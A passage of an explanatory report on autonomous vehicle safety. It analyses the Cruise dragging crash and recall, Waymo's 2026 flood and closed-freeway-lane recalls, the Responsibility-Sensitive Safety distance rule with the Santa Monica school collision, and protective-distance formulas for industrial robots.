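- **The remote staff.** Cruise's assistance centre connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, and one operator reported seeing and hearing the bumps. By then the car was already pulling over, because its design did not make it wait for anyone.

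The car stopped because its software made a second wrong diagnosis. Her body resisted the car's motion, which triggered the traction control at 3.8 seconds, and the left rear wheel's rotation stopped matching that of the other wheels. At 5.8 seconds the software misidentified this as a fault in the car, which according to Luu's notes was a failed wheel speed sensor. The car had reached a top speed of 7.7 mph, and the software brought it to rest over the next three seconds. Without that diagnosis, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet in search of a place to stop.

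A pedestrian had disappeared beside the car a few seconds earlier, so these signals together had one obvious explanation, even though each had an innocent explanation on its own. Wheels slip on wet paint, and cameras pick up stray shapes. The software had no step that combined the signals, and once it had chosen its response, it did not reconsider what it had hit. Exponent and Koopman agree that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some sort of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

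### The minimal risk condition

The car was pulling over because its designers wanted it to stop somewhere safe. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation, calls this state a minimal risk condition and defines it as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car may reach it by stopping in its lane or by making a longer manoeuvre out of traffic. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) lists the usual fallback behaviours as slowing down, pulling over to the curb, stopping and switching on the hazard lights.

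Despite its name, the condition does not have to carry the lowest possible risk. Its definition is also about avoiding a crash, so it does little for someone the car has already hit. Pulling over protects against other traffic, which can matter a great deal on a motorway. *Automated vehicles* (2026) treats the hard shoulder as usually the least risky place to stop and a traffic lane as usually unsafe, but warns that trying to reach a better position can add risk.

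Under the losses assumed in the earlier comparison of stopping with driving on, pulling over is the cautious choice only if the probability that somebody is under the car or against it is below 2%. On an ordinary trip that probability is practically zero, so a car with a failing sensor should pull over. Just after the car has hit something that may be a person and can no longer detect it, the probability is far above 2%, and pulling over is reckless.

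A fallback therefore needs its own check, using evidence that does not come from the diagnosis that triggered it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. Koopman proposes the stricter condition that the car should not move until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who may be underneath it. Cruise's car could not have met this condition because it had no clear view of the space beneath it, so it would have stayed where it was. The remote staff connected quickly, so waiting for them to look would have kept the car stopped on a city street at night for a few seconds.

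Koopman suspects that Cruise automated the pullover because its stranded cars had blocked traffic and drawn heavy criticism. The published documents do not confirm this, but the recall notice lists limiting "other disruption" as one purpose of the manoeuvre. A former executive quoted by Luu called pullovers "magic pixie dust" that developers rely on to make their cars safe.

The definition of a minimal risk condition can add to the pressure to move. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), criticised the SAE wording because it lets a poorly designed car count any stop it can manage as a minimal risk condition. Smith proposed separating the *attainable* condition, the best the car's own system can do, from the *expected* condition, what a sound system could do in the same vehicle and surroundings. The expected condition would normally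 be outside the traffic lanes. In one of Smith's examples, a car loses its sensors in a collision with a deer and cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. It should stop in its lane, and its developer should count that as a failure of the system. This distinction would suit the San Francisco case well, because a developer can hold its cars to the higher standard without having them move when they cannot tell whether the way is clear.

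International rules largely leave open how and where an automated car should stop. The United Nations (2026) has sent governments a regulation on automated driving, which counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, allows end states ranging from a stop in the lane to the nearest parking spot and does not prescribe how the car gets there. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a related SAE proposal on reporting failures to reach one of these end states. The proposal's rationale is that the regulation does not require developers to report a stop in an unsafe place or conflicts during the manoeuvre.

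### The recall

Cruise did not at first point out the dragging to regulators, and on 24 October California suspended the company's permit to run cars without drivers. In November Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes the defect as pulling over when the car should stay still, which could happen after a collision with a pedestrian lying low in its path. Cruise updated the collision detection software and stated that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October, but did not explain how the new version locates an impact or what it does when the evidence conflicts.

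Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the defect could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over 5 million miles when the crash happened. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 40% at a rate of one per 10 million miles, and about 5% at one per 100 million. The higher rate fits the record better, although a single crash is not enough to determine the rate.

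The recall dealt only with what the car did after the impact, not with its speeding up toward a person in a crosswalk or ignoring a collision in the next lane. NHTSA had opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It closed that investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise had gone out of business (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025).

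Robotaxis from another company, Zoox, had a similar weakness. In May 2025 a person on an electric scooter ran into a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then began to move, but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that a car that was stopped or barely moving could stop detecting a person lying next to it and then drive off. In this case, the software treated the rider as gone once it could no longer detect them. Zoox considered the danger smaller at higher speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff. It updated 270 vehicles.

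## Waymo cars on flooded roads and closed freeway lanes, 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, kept growing after Cruise closed. By November 2026 its driverless cars were making over half a million trips a week, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. That year Waymo recalled thousands of cars for driving into floodwater, and twice recalled them for driving into closed freeway lanes. A recall of this kind is a formal notice that the company has found a safety defect and intends to fix it, usually with new software, and it does not take cars off the road.

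### Slowing for water without stopping

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross but continued at reduced speed. The flood, in San Antonio, Texas, swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

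The cars in Tempe and San Francisco had acted on wrong estimates as if they were certain. This car had detected the danger and responded to it, but with an action that helps only if the water is shallow. Some invented losses show the problem:

| Response | Loss if the water is shallow | Loss if the water is deep |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going at 40 mph | 50 | 1,000 |
| Slow down and drive through | 2 | 1,000 |
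| Stop before the water | 20 | 20 |

Slowing down is better than keeping speed unless the water is certain to be deep, so a planner that compared only those two options would always slow down. Stopping becomes better than both once the probability of deep water passes about 1.8%. Slowing down reduces the harm from hazards such as potholes, but it doesn't reduce the loss in deep water, because a flood can carry off a slow car as easily as a fast one.

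Slowing would have been useful as the first part of a stop. With the delay and wet-road braking assumed earlier, a car needs about 73 metres to stop from 40 mph and about 20 metres from 20 mph. A car that slows early to 20 mph can keep examining the water until it is 20 metres away, when it must start braking to a stop unless it has good evidence that the water is shallow. The recall describes the defect as slowing but not stopping, so the car lacked this last step.

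### Past the signs and between the cones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following spring, its cars entered freeway construction zones thirteen times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way.

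Waymo said its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company did not name those hazards or say how many cars each cause affected.

A passenger's account is consistent with the second cause but cannot confirm it. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade described a May trip in which the car sped up where lanes were merging, despite "cars all over the place" and construction signs, flashing lights and police ahead. Police chased the car until it left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

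The two causes need different repairs. Better perception or calibration could correct the estimate of a car that fails to recognise a closure, but a car that ranks hazards wrongly may make the wrong choice even with a good estimate. It could put a probability of 0.95 on the lane being closed and enter anyway, if its planner treats entering a closed lane as a minor fault and conflict with a merging car as a serious one. A planner that scores trajectories by their distance from other vehicles would also tend to favour a closed lane, because it is mostly free of traffic, even though people may be working there beyond the range of the car's sensors.

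### Acting on a suspicion

Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and began installing new software on 16 June. In the first version of the recall report, filed with NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised that its cars would better detect and avoid construction zones. In the July version, it specified that the new software recognises the zones better, ranks them higher against other hazards, and reduces speed when the car detects that it "may be" in one.

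The last change lets the car respond to weaker evidence. Suppose driving through a construction zone carries an expected loss of 1,000 units at full speed and 300 at low speed, and slowing down adds a loss of 2 whether or not there is a zone. Slowing is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a zone is above about 0.3%. If the car slowed only when a zone was more likely than not, it would drive at full speed in every case between 0.3% and 50%. Stopping needs stronger evidence because it adds a larger loss. With the 20 units assumed earlier, it is worthwhile only when the probability is above 2%.

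Slowing down failed in the flood, but in a closed freeway lane it does reduce the harm. With the same delay on a dry road, a car needs about 99 metres to stop from 65 mph and 32 metres from 35 mph, so a slower car can stop for a worker who would have been too close at the higher speed.

Acting on weak evidence produces false alarms. If a car passes 1,000 open stretches of freeway for every closed one, and wrongly suspects 1% of the open ones, it will slow down needlessly ten times for each closed stretch. At 2 units of harm each, those slowdowns total 20 units, far less than the harm of entering one closed stretch at speed. Slowing down would do more harm in dense traffic, where the driver behind has no reason to expect it on an open freeway.

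The rule also has two gaps. It applies when the car may be *in* a construction zone, so it can make entering one less dangerous but can't prevent it. And if the software detects nothing unusual about a row of cones, its estimate of the chance that the car is in a construction zone stays near zero, and the car keeps its speed even if the threshold is very low.

### The incidents after the fix

All of Waymo's driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the return of the service to 29 July, starting in Phoenix. The same error came back in the autumn. The sequence below combines the second closed-lane recall, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), with dates from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which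 licenses driverless cars in the state. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported the DMV's dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo counts eight closed-lane incidents |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active construction closure on US 101, south of San Francisco |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are holding back traffic on Interstate 280; Waymo restricts its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes |
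| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| 11 November | California bans driverless Waymo cars from its freeways; Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files the second closed-lane recall |

Waymo told regulators that these eleven closed-lane incidents involved no collisions or injuries, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covers 4,488 cars and that Waymo was still working on a final remedy at the end of November.

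There were thirteen entries in 38 days in the spring and eleven in 40 days in the autumn. The fleet had grown in between and had started using freeways in Austin, Texas, so the rate per mile may have fallen, but the software update had not removed the error.

Police on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody passes, usually to let a crew clear debris or an accident ahead. Anyone working ahead would have believed the road was closed. The Waymo car drove past slowed traffic, briefly used the shoulder and tried to get around the patrol cars until officers blocked its path.

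The June software had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but according to the recall report, the improvement applies when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break has no cones or construction signs. If the improvement did depend on that detection, it would not have switched on during the traffic break, and it would also fail to switch on whenever a car missed a real construction zone.

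On the same day as the second closed-lane recall, Waymo filed a separate recall about officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision on 8 May in which a car obeyed an officer, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Cruise's software had also lost track of a person it could no longer detect, but in Waymo's case the person was giving the car instructions. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

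An earlier Waymo software fix had also disappointed. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because they were passing stopped school buses. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A fix that handles the recorded incidents may fail when the cones, signs or buses are arranged differently. Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash was weak evidence for the same reason.

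### Restricting where the cars may drive

Waymo first responded to the San Antonio flood by restricting its cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they may drive, without changing how they react to water. On the day of the incident, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy.

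This restriction is a robot's outermost safety margin because it works even when the software detects nothing wrong. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one has no reason to brake or pull over. But it needs only a map and its own position to stay off freeways, because people have already decided that it should not drive there.

A partial restriction is less reliable than a complete one because it requires predicting where the hazard will be. Three days after Waymo restricted its cars' exposure to closed lanes in November, three cars entered lanes closed by cones. To avoid closed lanes, Waymo has to know about them, and crews can close a lane at short notice. The flood restriction also depended on forecasting. In May, a few weeks after introducing it, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas during extreme weather, SFist (2026) reported. CBS News attributes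 the pause to cars entering flooded streets. Waymo replaced the partial restriction with a complete one in both cases.

A complete restriction on freeway driving is easy to enforce, but it rules out far more trips than the dangerous ones. Waymo stopped all its freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin because of a small number of closures. During the first pause in May, passengers could not take a freeway route to San Francisco's airport over a holiday weekend. City streets are slower and expose the car to more crossings and pedestrians.

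California's order bans both driverless testing and passenger service on freeways, and has no end date. The DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action. It will reconsider the order once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. They can intervene if the software misreads a closure, but only if they stay attentive, which the operator in Tempe did not.

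### What a fleet average measures

Waymo has a strong safety record overall. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, reported by Fortune in November, found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company also reports 95% fewer serious crashes (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but a Los Angeles Times analysis found that the crash rate per million miles fell (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*). The rate is the better measure of safety, because a larger fleet can have more accidents even if each car becomes safer.

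An 82% reduction over that distance is good evidence that replacing typical human-driven trips with Waymo trips prevents injuries, but weak evidence about closed lanes, because an average weights each situation by its share of the miles. Suppose one mile in 100,000 involves a closed lane or a flood, and that in those miles the cars injure people at 100 times the ordinary human rate. This would add 100/100,000, or 0.1%, of the human rate to the fleet's total. The reduction would fall from 82% to 81.9%, a change too small to reveal the problem.

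The closed-lane incidents in the autumn do not lower the average, because they caused no crashes and the analysis ended in June. It is encouraging that they caused no harm, but eleven incidents are too few to show that the danger is low. Even if the incidents were independent, eleven in a row without harm would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an injury risk as high as 24% per entry.

The errors were probably not independent. Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so if one car misreads an arrangement of cones, the next is likely to misread it too. Five cars made the error on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area, and three on each of two days in November. Among human drivers, one driver's error does not make the next driver likely to repeat it. CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024) describes an earlier example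 in Phoenix, where a truck was towing a pickup backwards and at an angle. One Waymo car wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car did the same.

A long record proves less when the cars share the same errors. Showing at the same confidence that the software misreads fewer than 1 in 100 closures would take about 300 closures without an error. These would have to be different closures, because thirty cars passing the same cones provide little more evidence than one. Shared errors also increase the harm that a single misread closure could cause, since several cars might drive toward the same road crew in succession. But the operator can change the behavior of the whole fleet at once. If one car entered a closed lane, automatically keeping the others off that stretch of freeway until a person had checked it might prevent more entries.

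Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. They are rare compared with half a million trips a week, but the same error recurred in April, May, October and November, and several cars often made it on the same day. The DMV's order fits this evidence reasonably well, since it removes the cars from the roads where they kept making the error and leaves them on city streets. It may also reduce safety if passengers make their freeway trips with human drivers instead. By Waymo's overall figures, human drivers have more than five times as many injury crashes per mile as its cars. But those figures cover only about half a year of public freeway rides, so they probably reflect mostly city driving and are a weaker guide to freeways.

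## A safe-distance rule for cars, and the child struck in Santa Monica

A fleet's past crash rate becomes a weaker guide to its safety each time the software changes. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, thought society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. They calculated that demonstrating this by mileage alone would take about 30 billion miles, and that the count would start again after every change to the planning software.

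They instead proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that a car can check from moment to moment and whose consequences they could prove.

### The minimum following distance

The simplest rule keeps a car from hitting the one in front. It covers the case where the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car takes a response time *ρ* to react and may even be speeding up during that time. Afterwards the rear car brakes only gently. To stop without a collision, it must have left a gap of at least

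*d* = *v_r·ρ* + ½*a·ρ*² + (*v_r* + *a·ρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v_f*²/(2*B*)

Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, *b* is its gentle braking rate, and *B* is the front car's hardest braking rate. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 5 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². The terms are then:

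- 10 metres that the rear car travels at its original speed during the response time
- 0.25 metres more because it may be accelerating
- 44.1 metres of gentle braking, from the 21 m/s it has now reached
- minus the 25 metres that the front car covers while braking hard

The minimum gap is about 29 metres, or one and a half seconds of driving. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

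| Assumption changed | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 29 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 44 m |
| Rear car brakes at 7 m/s² | 17 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 34 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 54 m |

A developer can therefore shorten the gap by 12 metres just by assuming better brakes. If the rear car then brakes at only 5 m/s² on a damp road, and the car in front brakes as hard as it can, the rear car will hit it at up to 11 m/s (25 mph).

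When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car has its response time to react and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that it will never hit the front car. The rear car starts at a safe distance, so the distance must become unsafe before a collision can happen. From that moment, the required braking either restores the gap or stops the car in time, and the same argument applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to confirm the result for cars travelling in line.

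### Reasonable worst cases

The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than *B*. Because the front car's braking ability is unknown, the safest choice would be to treat every car ahead as if it could stop instantly. At 20 m/s that would require a gap of 54 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that traffic could not flow normally with such gaps. They based their standard on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A car following RSS is designed to allow for the worst that others might reasonably do, and the researchers wanted regulators to decide what counts as reasonable.

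RSS also has rules for cutting in, right of way and limited visibility, and it requires a car to avoid an accident that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another. If everyone followed the rules, no collisions would occur. Since not everyone does, RSS guarantees only that the car will not *cause* a collision. For example, a pedestrian waiting at a red light may step out when an approaching car is too close to stop. Under RSS the car is not responsible, and it need not have slowed down beforehand.

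Standard 2846, published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, sets out a minimum list of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. Developers have to consider these assumptions in safety models such as RSS. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) raises the question of whether a car should expect people to jump sideways into the road at any moment, or only what experience makes foreseeable. According to IEEE, a 2025 amendment covers lane changes and more types of road user. Separate IEEE guidance (2024) covers how to choose values for a particular scene and update them as it develops. Two cars that use the same formula with different assumptions can drive very differently past the same school.

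### When the perceived positions are wrong

The main objection to RSS is that its formulas assume the perceived positions and speeds are correct. If the car in the example overestimates the front car's speed by 10%, it calculates a minimum gap about 5 metres too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a car travelling at 30 m/s detects a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. The car must start braking at 3 m/s² if the vehicle is in its lane, but need not brake hard if the vehicle is at the roadside. An error of 5 metres, about 3% of the distance, can make the car mistake one situation for the other.

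The researchers handle such errors in a separate argument. They propose three perception subsystems that use different technologies. Each judges whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability *p* per hour, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two miss it together is at most 3*p*². If *p* is 1 in 100,000, that chance is at most 3 in 10 billion, which is below their target of 1 in a billion. Developers could then test each subsystem for about 100,000 hours instead of testing the whole car for a billion.

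This depends heavily on the subsystems' misses being independent. If any two subsystems shared one miss in a hundred, the chance of a joint miss could be as high as 3 in 10 million per hour, 300 times the target. The researchers' formula includes a factor for such dependence, but their test is too short to measure it. Even at that rate, the chance of seeing a single joint miss in 100,000 hours of driving would be only about 3%.

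They give physical reasons to expect the sensors' errors to be nearly independent. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. In fog, a camera tends to miss real objects and a lidar to report false ones. But different sensors do not help if the same software misinterprets all their data, as Uber's did in Tempe. A majority vote would protect against this only if each subsystem also had its own software for labelling objects and predicting their paths. With a majority vote, the car also ignores a real danger that only one subsystem recognises.

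Another answer is to build the perception uncertainty into the distance. In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) enlarge the RSS distance until the probability that it is too short falls below a chosen limit. Changing that limit let them trade safety against performance in a simulated motorway merge. The method addresses the objection more directly than redundancy does, but it needs a well-calibrated estimate of the perception error.

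### People hidden from view

Redundant sensors help least when something blocks the view, because a tall vehicle can hide a child from every camera and lidar on the car at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the most cautious assumption, that any hidden spot may contain something moving at the worst possible speed, because a car could then never pull out past a building. Under RSS, a car must allow for hidden road users, but only for those moving within set speed limits. In one example, a child is behind a parked car, and the researchers conclude that the driver may assume a hidden pedestrian will not run out.

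That is a weak rule for a street outside a school. But the limits may depend on the place and the conditions, so a developer could keep the model and assume that hidden children run into the road near schools at the start of the school day. The paper does not give values for such cases.

### The collision in Santa Monica

A Waymo car met this situation on 23 January 2026 in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary facts, partly from video recorded by the car and a school camera. At about 8:30 a.m. the car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school, turned left and drove north with nobody on board. It was daylight and the road was dry. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were waiting in line at a stop sign. A 9-year-old girl got out of the fifth vehicle and crossed quickly in front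 of it, behind a large SUV.

The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit the child near its front right headlight, and stopped almost immediately. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. A remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed. Waymo's crash report, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists 6 mph, but that figure also comes from the company.

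The speed limit at the scene was 25 mph, in a school zone. About 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, the car had left an adjoining zone with a limit of 15 mph. It could have accelerated normally from 15 to 17 mph after the boundary, so the published speed of 17 mph does not show that it broke the lower limit.

Five days after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It also noted a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area. NHTSA says the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB describes a queue of traffic. The NTSB's version is probably more reliable because it cites the video.

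NHTSA is also examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether they obey speed limits. It asked Waymo how the cars identify these zones and how they detect children and groups of children. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The NTSB still listed all aspects of the crash as under investigation in September 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have closed its inquiry.

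### The modelled human driver

For comparison, Waymo also used a computer model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph "in this same situation". The Robot Report, a trade publication, noted that this was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

If the car took half a second to respond and then braked at between 5 and 8 m/s², the girl appeared about 7 to 9 metres ahead of it. The modelled driver, braking equally hard from 17 mph and hitting her at 14 mph, would have started braking 0.3 to 0.4 seconds later than the car did, and so would have responded in under a second. That is fast compared with the 2 to 3 seconds that Exponent allowed for a human driver at night in its analysis of the Cruise crash. Waymo's claim that its car reacted better than most people would have is therefore plausible.

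But the comparison assumes the human driver was going as fast as the car, so it doesn't settle NHTSA's question about caution. At 10 mph, the modelled driver would have stopped more than 2 metres short of the girl, despite reacting more slowly. At the 25 mph limit, the same driver would have hit her before starting to brake. Speed mattered more here than reaction time, so a human could have done better or worse than the car depending on how fast they were driving. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco, quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, noted that Waymo's cars obey the limit in school zones while many people do not.

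### Slowing to 10 mph

With the half-second delay and 5 m/s² braking used earlier, the stopping distance from 17 mph (7.6 m/s) is 3.8 + 5.8 = 9.6 metres. From 10 mph (4.5 m/s) it is 2.2 + 2.0 = 4.2 metres. The last column shows what happens if a child steps out at exactly the distance in which the slowest car can stop:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Impact speed if a child appears 4.2 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
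| 17 mph | 9.6 m | 16 mph |
| 15 mph | 7.8 m | 13 mph |
| 10 mph | 4.2 m | Stops in time |

At 17 mph, the car travels nearly all of the 4.2 metres before its brakes begin to act. In Santa Monica the girl appeared further away, and a much smaller reduction in speed might have been enough. A car that has braked to 6 mph needs less than another metre to stop, so under the same assumptions one approaching at 16 mph would have stopped just short of her. She had also crossed almost the whole width of the car, from its left side to its right headlight, and might have cleared it if it had arrived a moment later. But she could as easily have run out a few metres closer, where only a much lower speed would have helped.

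Even at 10 mph, a car can hit a child who runs out immediately in front of it. Suppose she emerges one metre to the side of the car's path, runs at 3 m/s and then stops in front of the car. At 17 mph the car hits her if she appears between 2.5 and 9.6 metres ahead. If she is any closer, the front of the car passes before she reaches its path. At 10 mph the range is 1.5 to 4.2 metres. The car crosses this range in 0.6 seconds, compared with 0.9 seconds for the range at 17 mph, so slowing down shortens the period in which running out would lead to a collision by about a third. The remaining collisions are less severe, because a car at 10 mph has about a third of the energy it has at 17 mph.

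Driving 100 metres past a school at 10 mph instead of 17 takes 22 seconds instead of 13. That delay is small, and it affects only the few trips that pass a school as children arrive. If the car also slowed to 10 mph beside every parked car, a three-mile trip along streets lined with them would take 18 minutes, instead of about 7 at 25 mph, and the car would hold up everyone behind it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned against this kind of driving because it blocks traffic and confuses other drivers.

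A car can avoid most of that delay by slowing only where a hidden child is likely. In Santa Monica, the school was on the map, it was drop-off time, and the car had just let out a passenger there. A queue of stopped vehicles beside the car was further reason to expect children to get out. None of these signs depended on detecting the girl. The planner would have to combine them rather than rely on the posted limits alone, because the 15 mph zone had ended about 12 metres before the place where the car hit her.

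## Protective distances and force limits for industrial robots

The international standard for industrial robots covers only workplaces that exclude the public, where the people near the machine are working adults, whereas the car in Santa Monica had to share its street with children. A factory also chooses where the robot stands, what it handles and from which side people can approach. It can therefore protect workers with fixed rules and separate sensors, so their safety does not depend on the robot correctly judging what is in front of it.

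The current rules for complete installations are in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the second part of ISO 10218. This edition incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification on people and robots sharing a workspace. The methods it covers include speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops before a person can touch it, and power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure.

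### The protective distance

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* (2023) defines the protective distance as the smallest gap that still lets the robot stop before it hits the person. The system recalculates it whenever either of them moves. The formula from ISO/TS 15066 adds up everything that can shrink the gap:

*S* = *v_h*(*t_r* + *t_s*) + *v_r·t_r* + *B* + *C* + *Z_d* + *Z_r*

- *v_h*(*t_r* + *t_s*) is how far the person walks while the system reacts and the robot stops.
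- *v_r·t_r* is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
- *B* is the robot's braking distance.
- *C* is how far a hand or foot can get into the monitored area before the sensor registers it.
- *Z_d* and *Z_r* are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot arm, moving at 1.0 m/s, needs another 0.3 seconds to stop. If nobody measures the person's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 m/s, or 2.0 m/s once the person is within half a metre. With a braking distance of 0.15 metres, an intrusion allowance of 0.2 metres and position errors of 0.1 metres in total, the distance is

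1.6 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.19 metres

More than half of this is the person's own movement. A poor sensor enlarges several of the other terms as well:

| Change to the example | Protective distance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.19 m |
| Reaction takes 0.5 seconds | 2.23 m |
| Position errors total 0.3 metres | 1.39 m |
| Sensor misses anything thinner than 70 mm | 1.44 m |
| Robot moves at 0.5 m/s | 0.79 m |

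The fourth row uses a rule from ISO 13855, the standard on where to place protective sensors. The rule sets the intrusion allowance at 8(*d* − 14) millimetres, where *d* is the smallest width, in millimetres, the sensor reliably detects. The 0.2 metres in the example corresponds to a *d* of 39 mm.

Delay adds the most to the protective distance because the person and the robot both keep moving during it. Each extra tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres. If the arm can reach one metre in every direction, the area people must stay out of while it runs at full speed grows from 15 to 33 square metres when the reaction time rises to half a second.

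The formula assumes a reasonable worst case, like the safe-distance rule for cars, so it does not cover every possible approach. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds, rather than the assumed 0.64 metres, and the arm could hit them. The formula also applies the same walking speed to everyone, although some research controllers adjust their margins to observed behaviour.

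In *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, Marvel and Norcross (2016) analysed and tested the formula at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They assign the monitoring to observer systems outside the robot, so the protective distance depends on the speed and accuracy of those systems, and an overconfident planner inside the robot cannot shorten it.

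### What a learned detector adds to the distance

Most factories use laser scanners or light beams for this job. These can detect an object but cannot distinguish a person from a trolley. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, tested four neural networks that find people in depth-camera images. They measured the longest delay between a flash of light and the moment the robot had slowed down. The delay was longest when the light flashed just after the camera had taken a picture, because the system then had to repeat most of its processing on the next one. They also compared the estimated positions with those from a motion-capture system.

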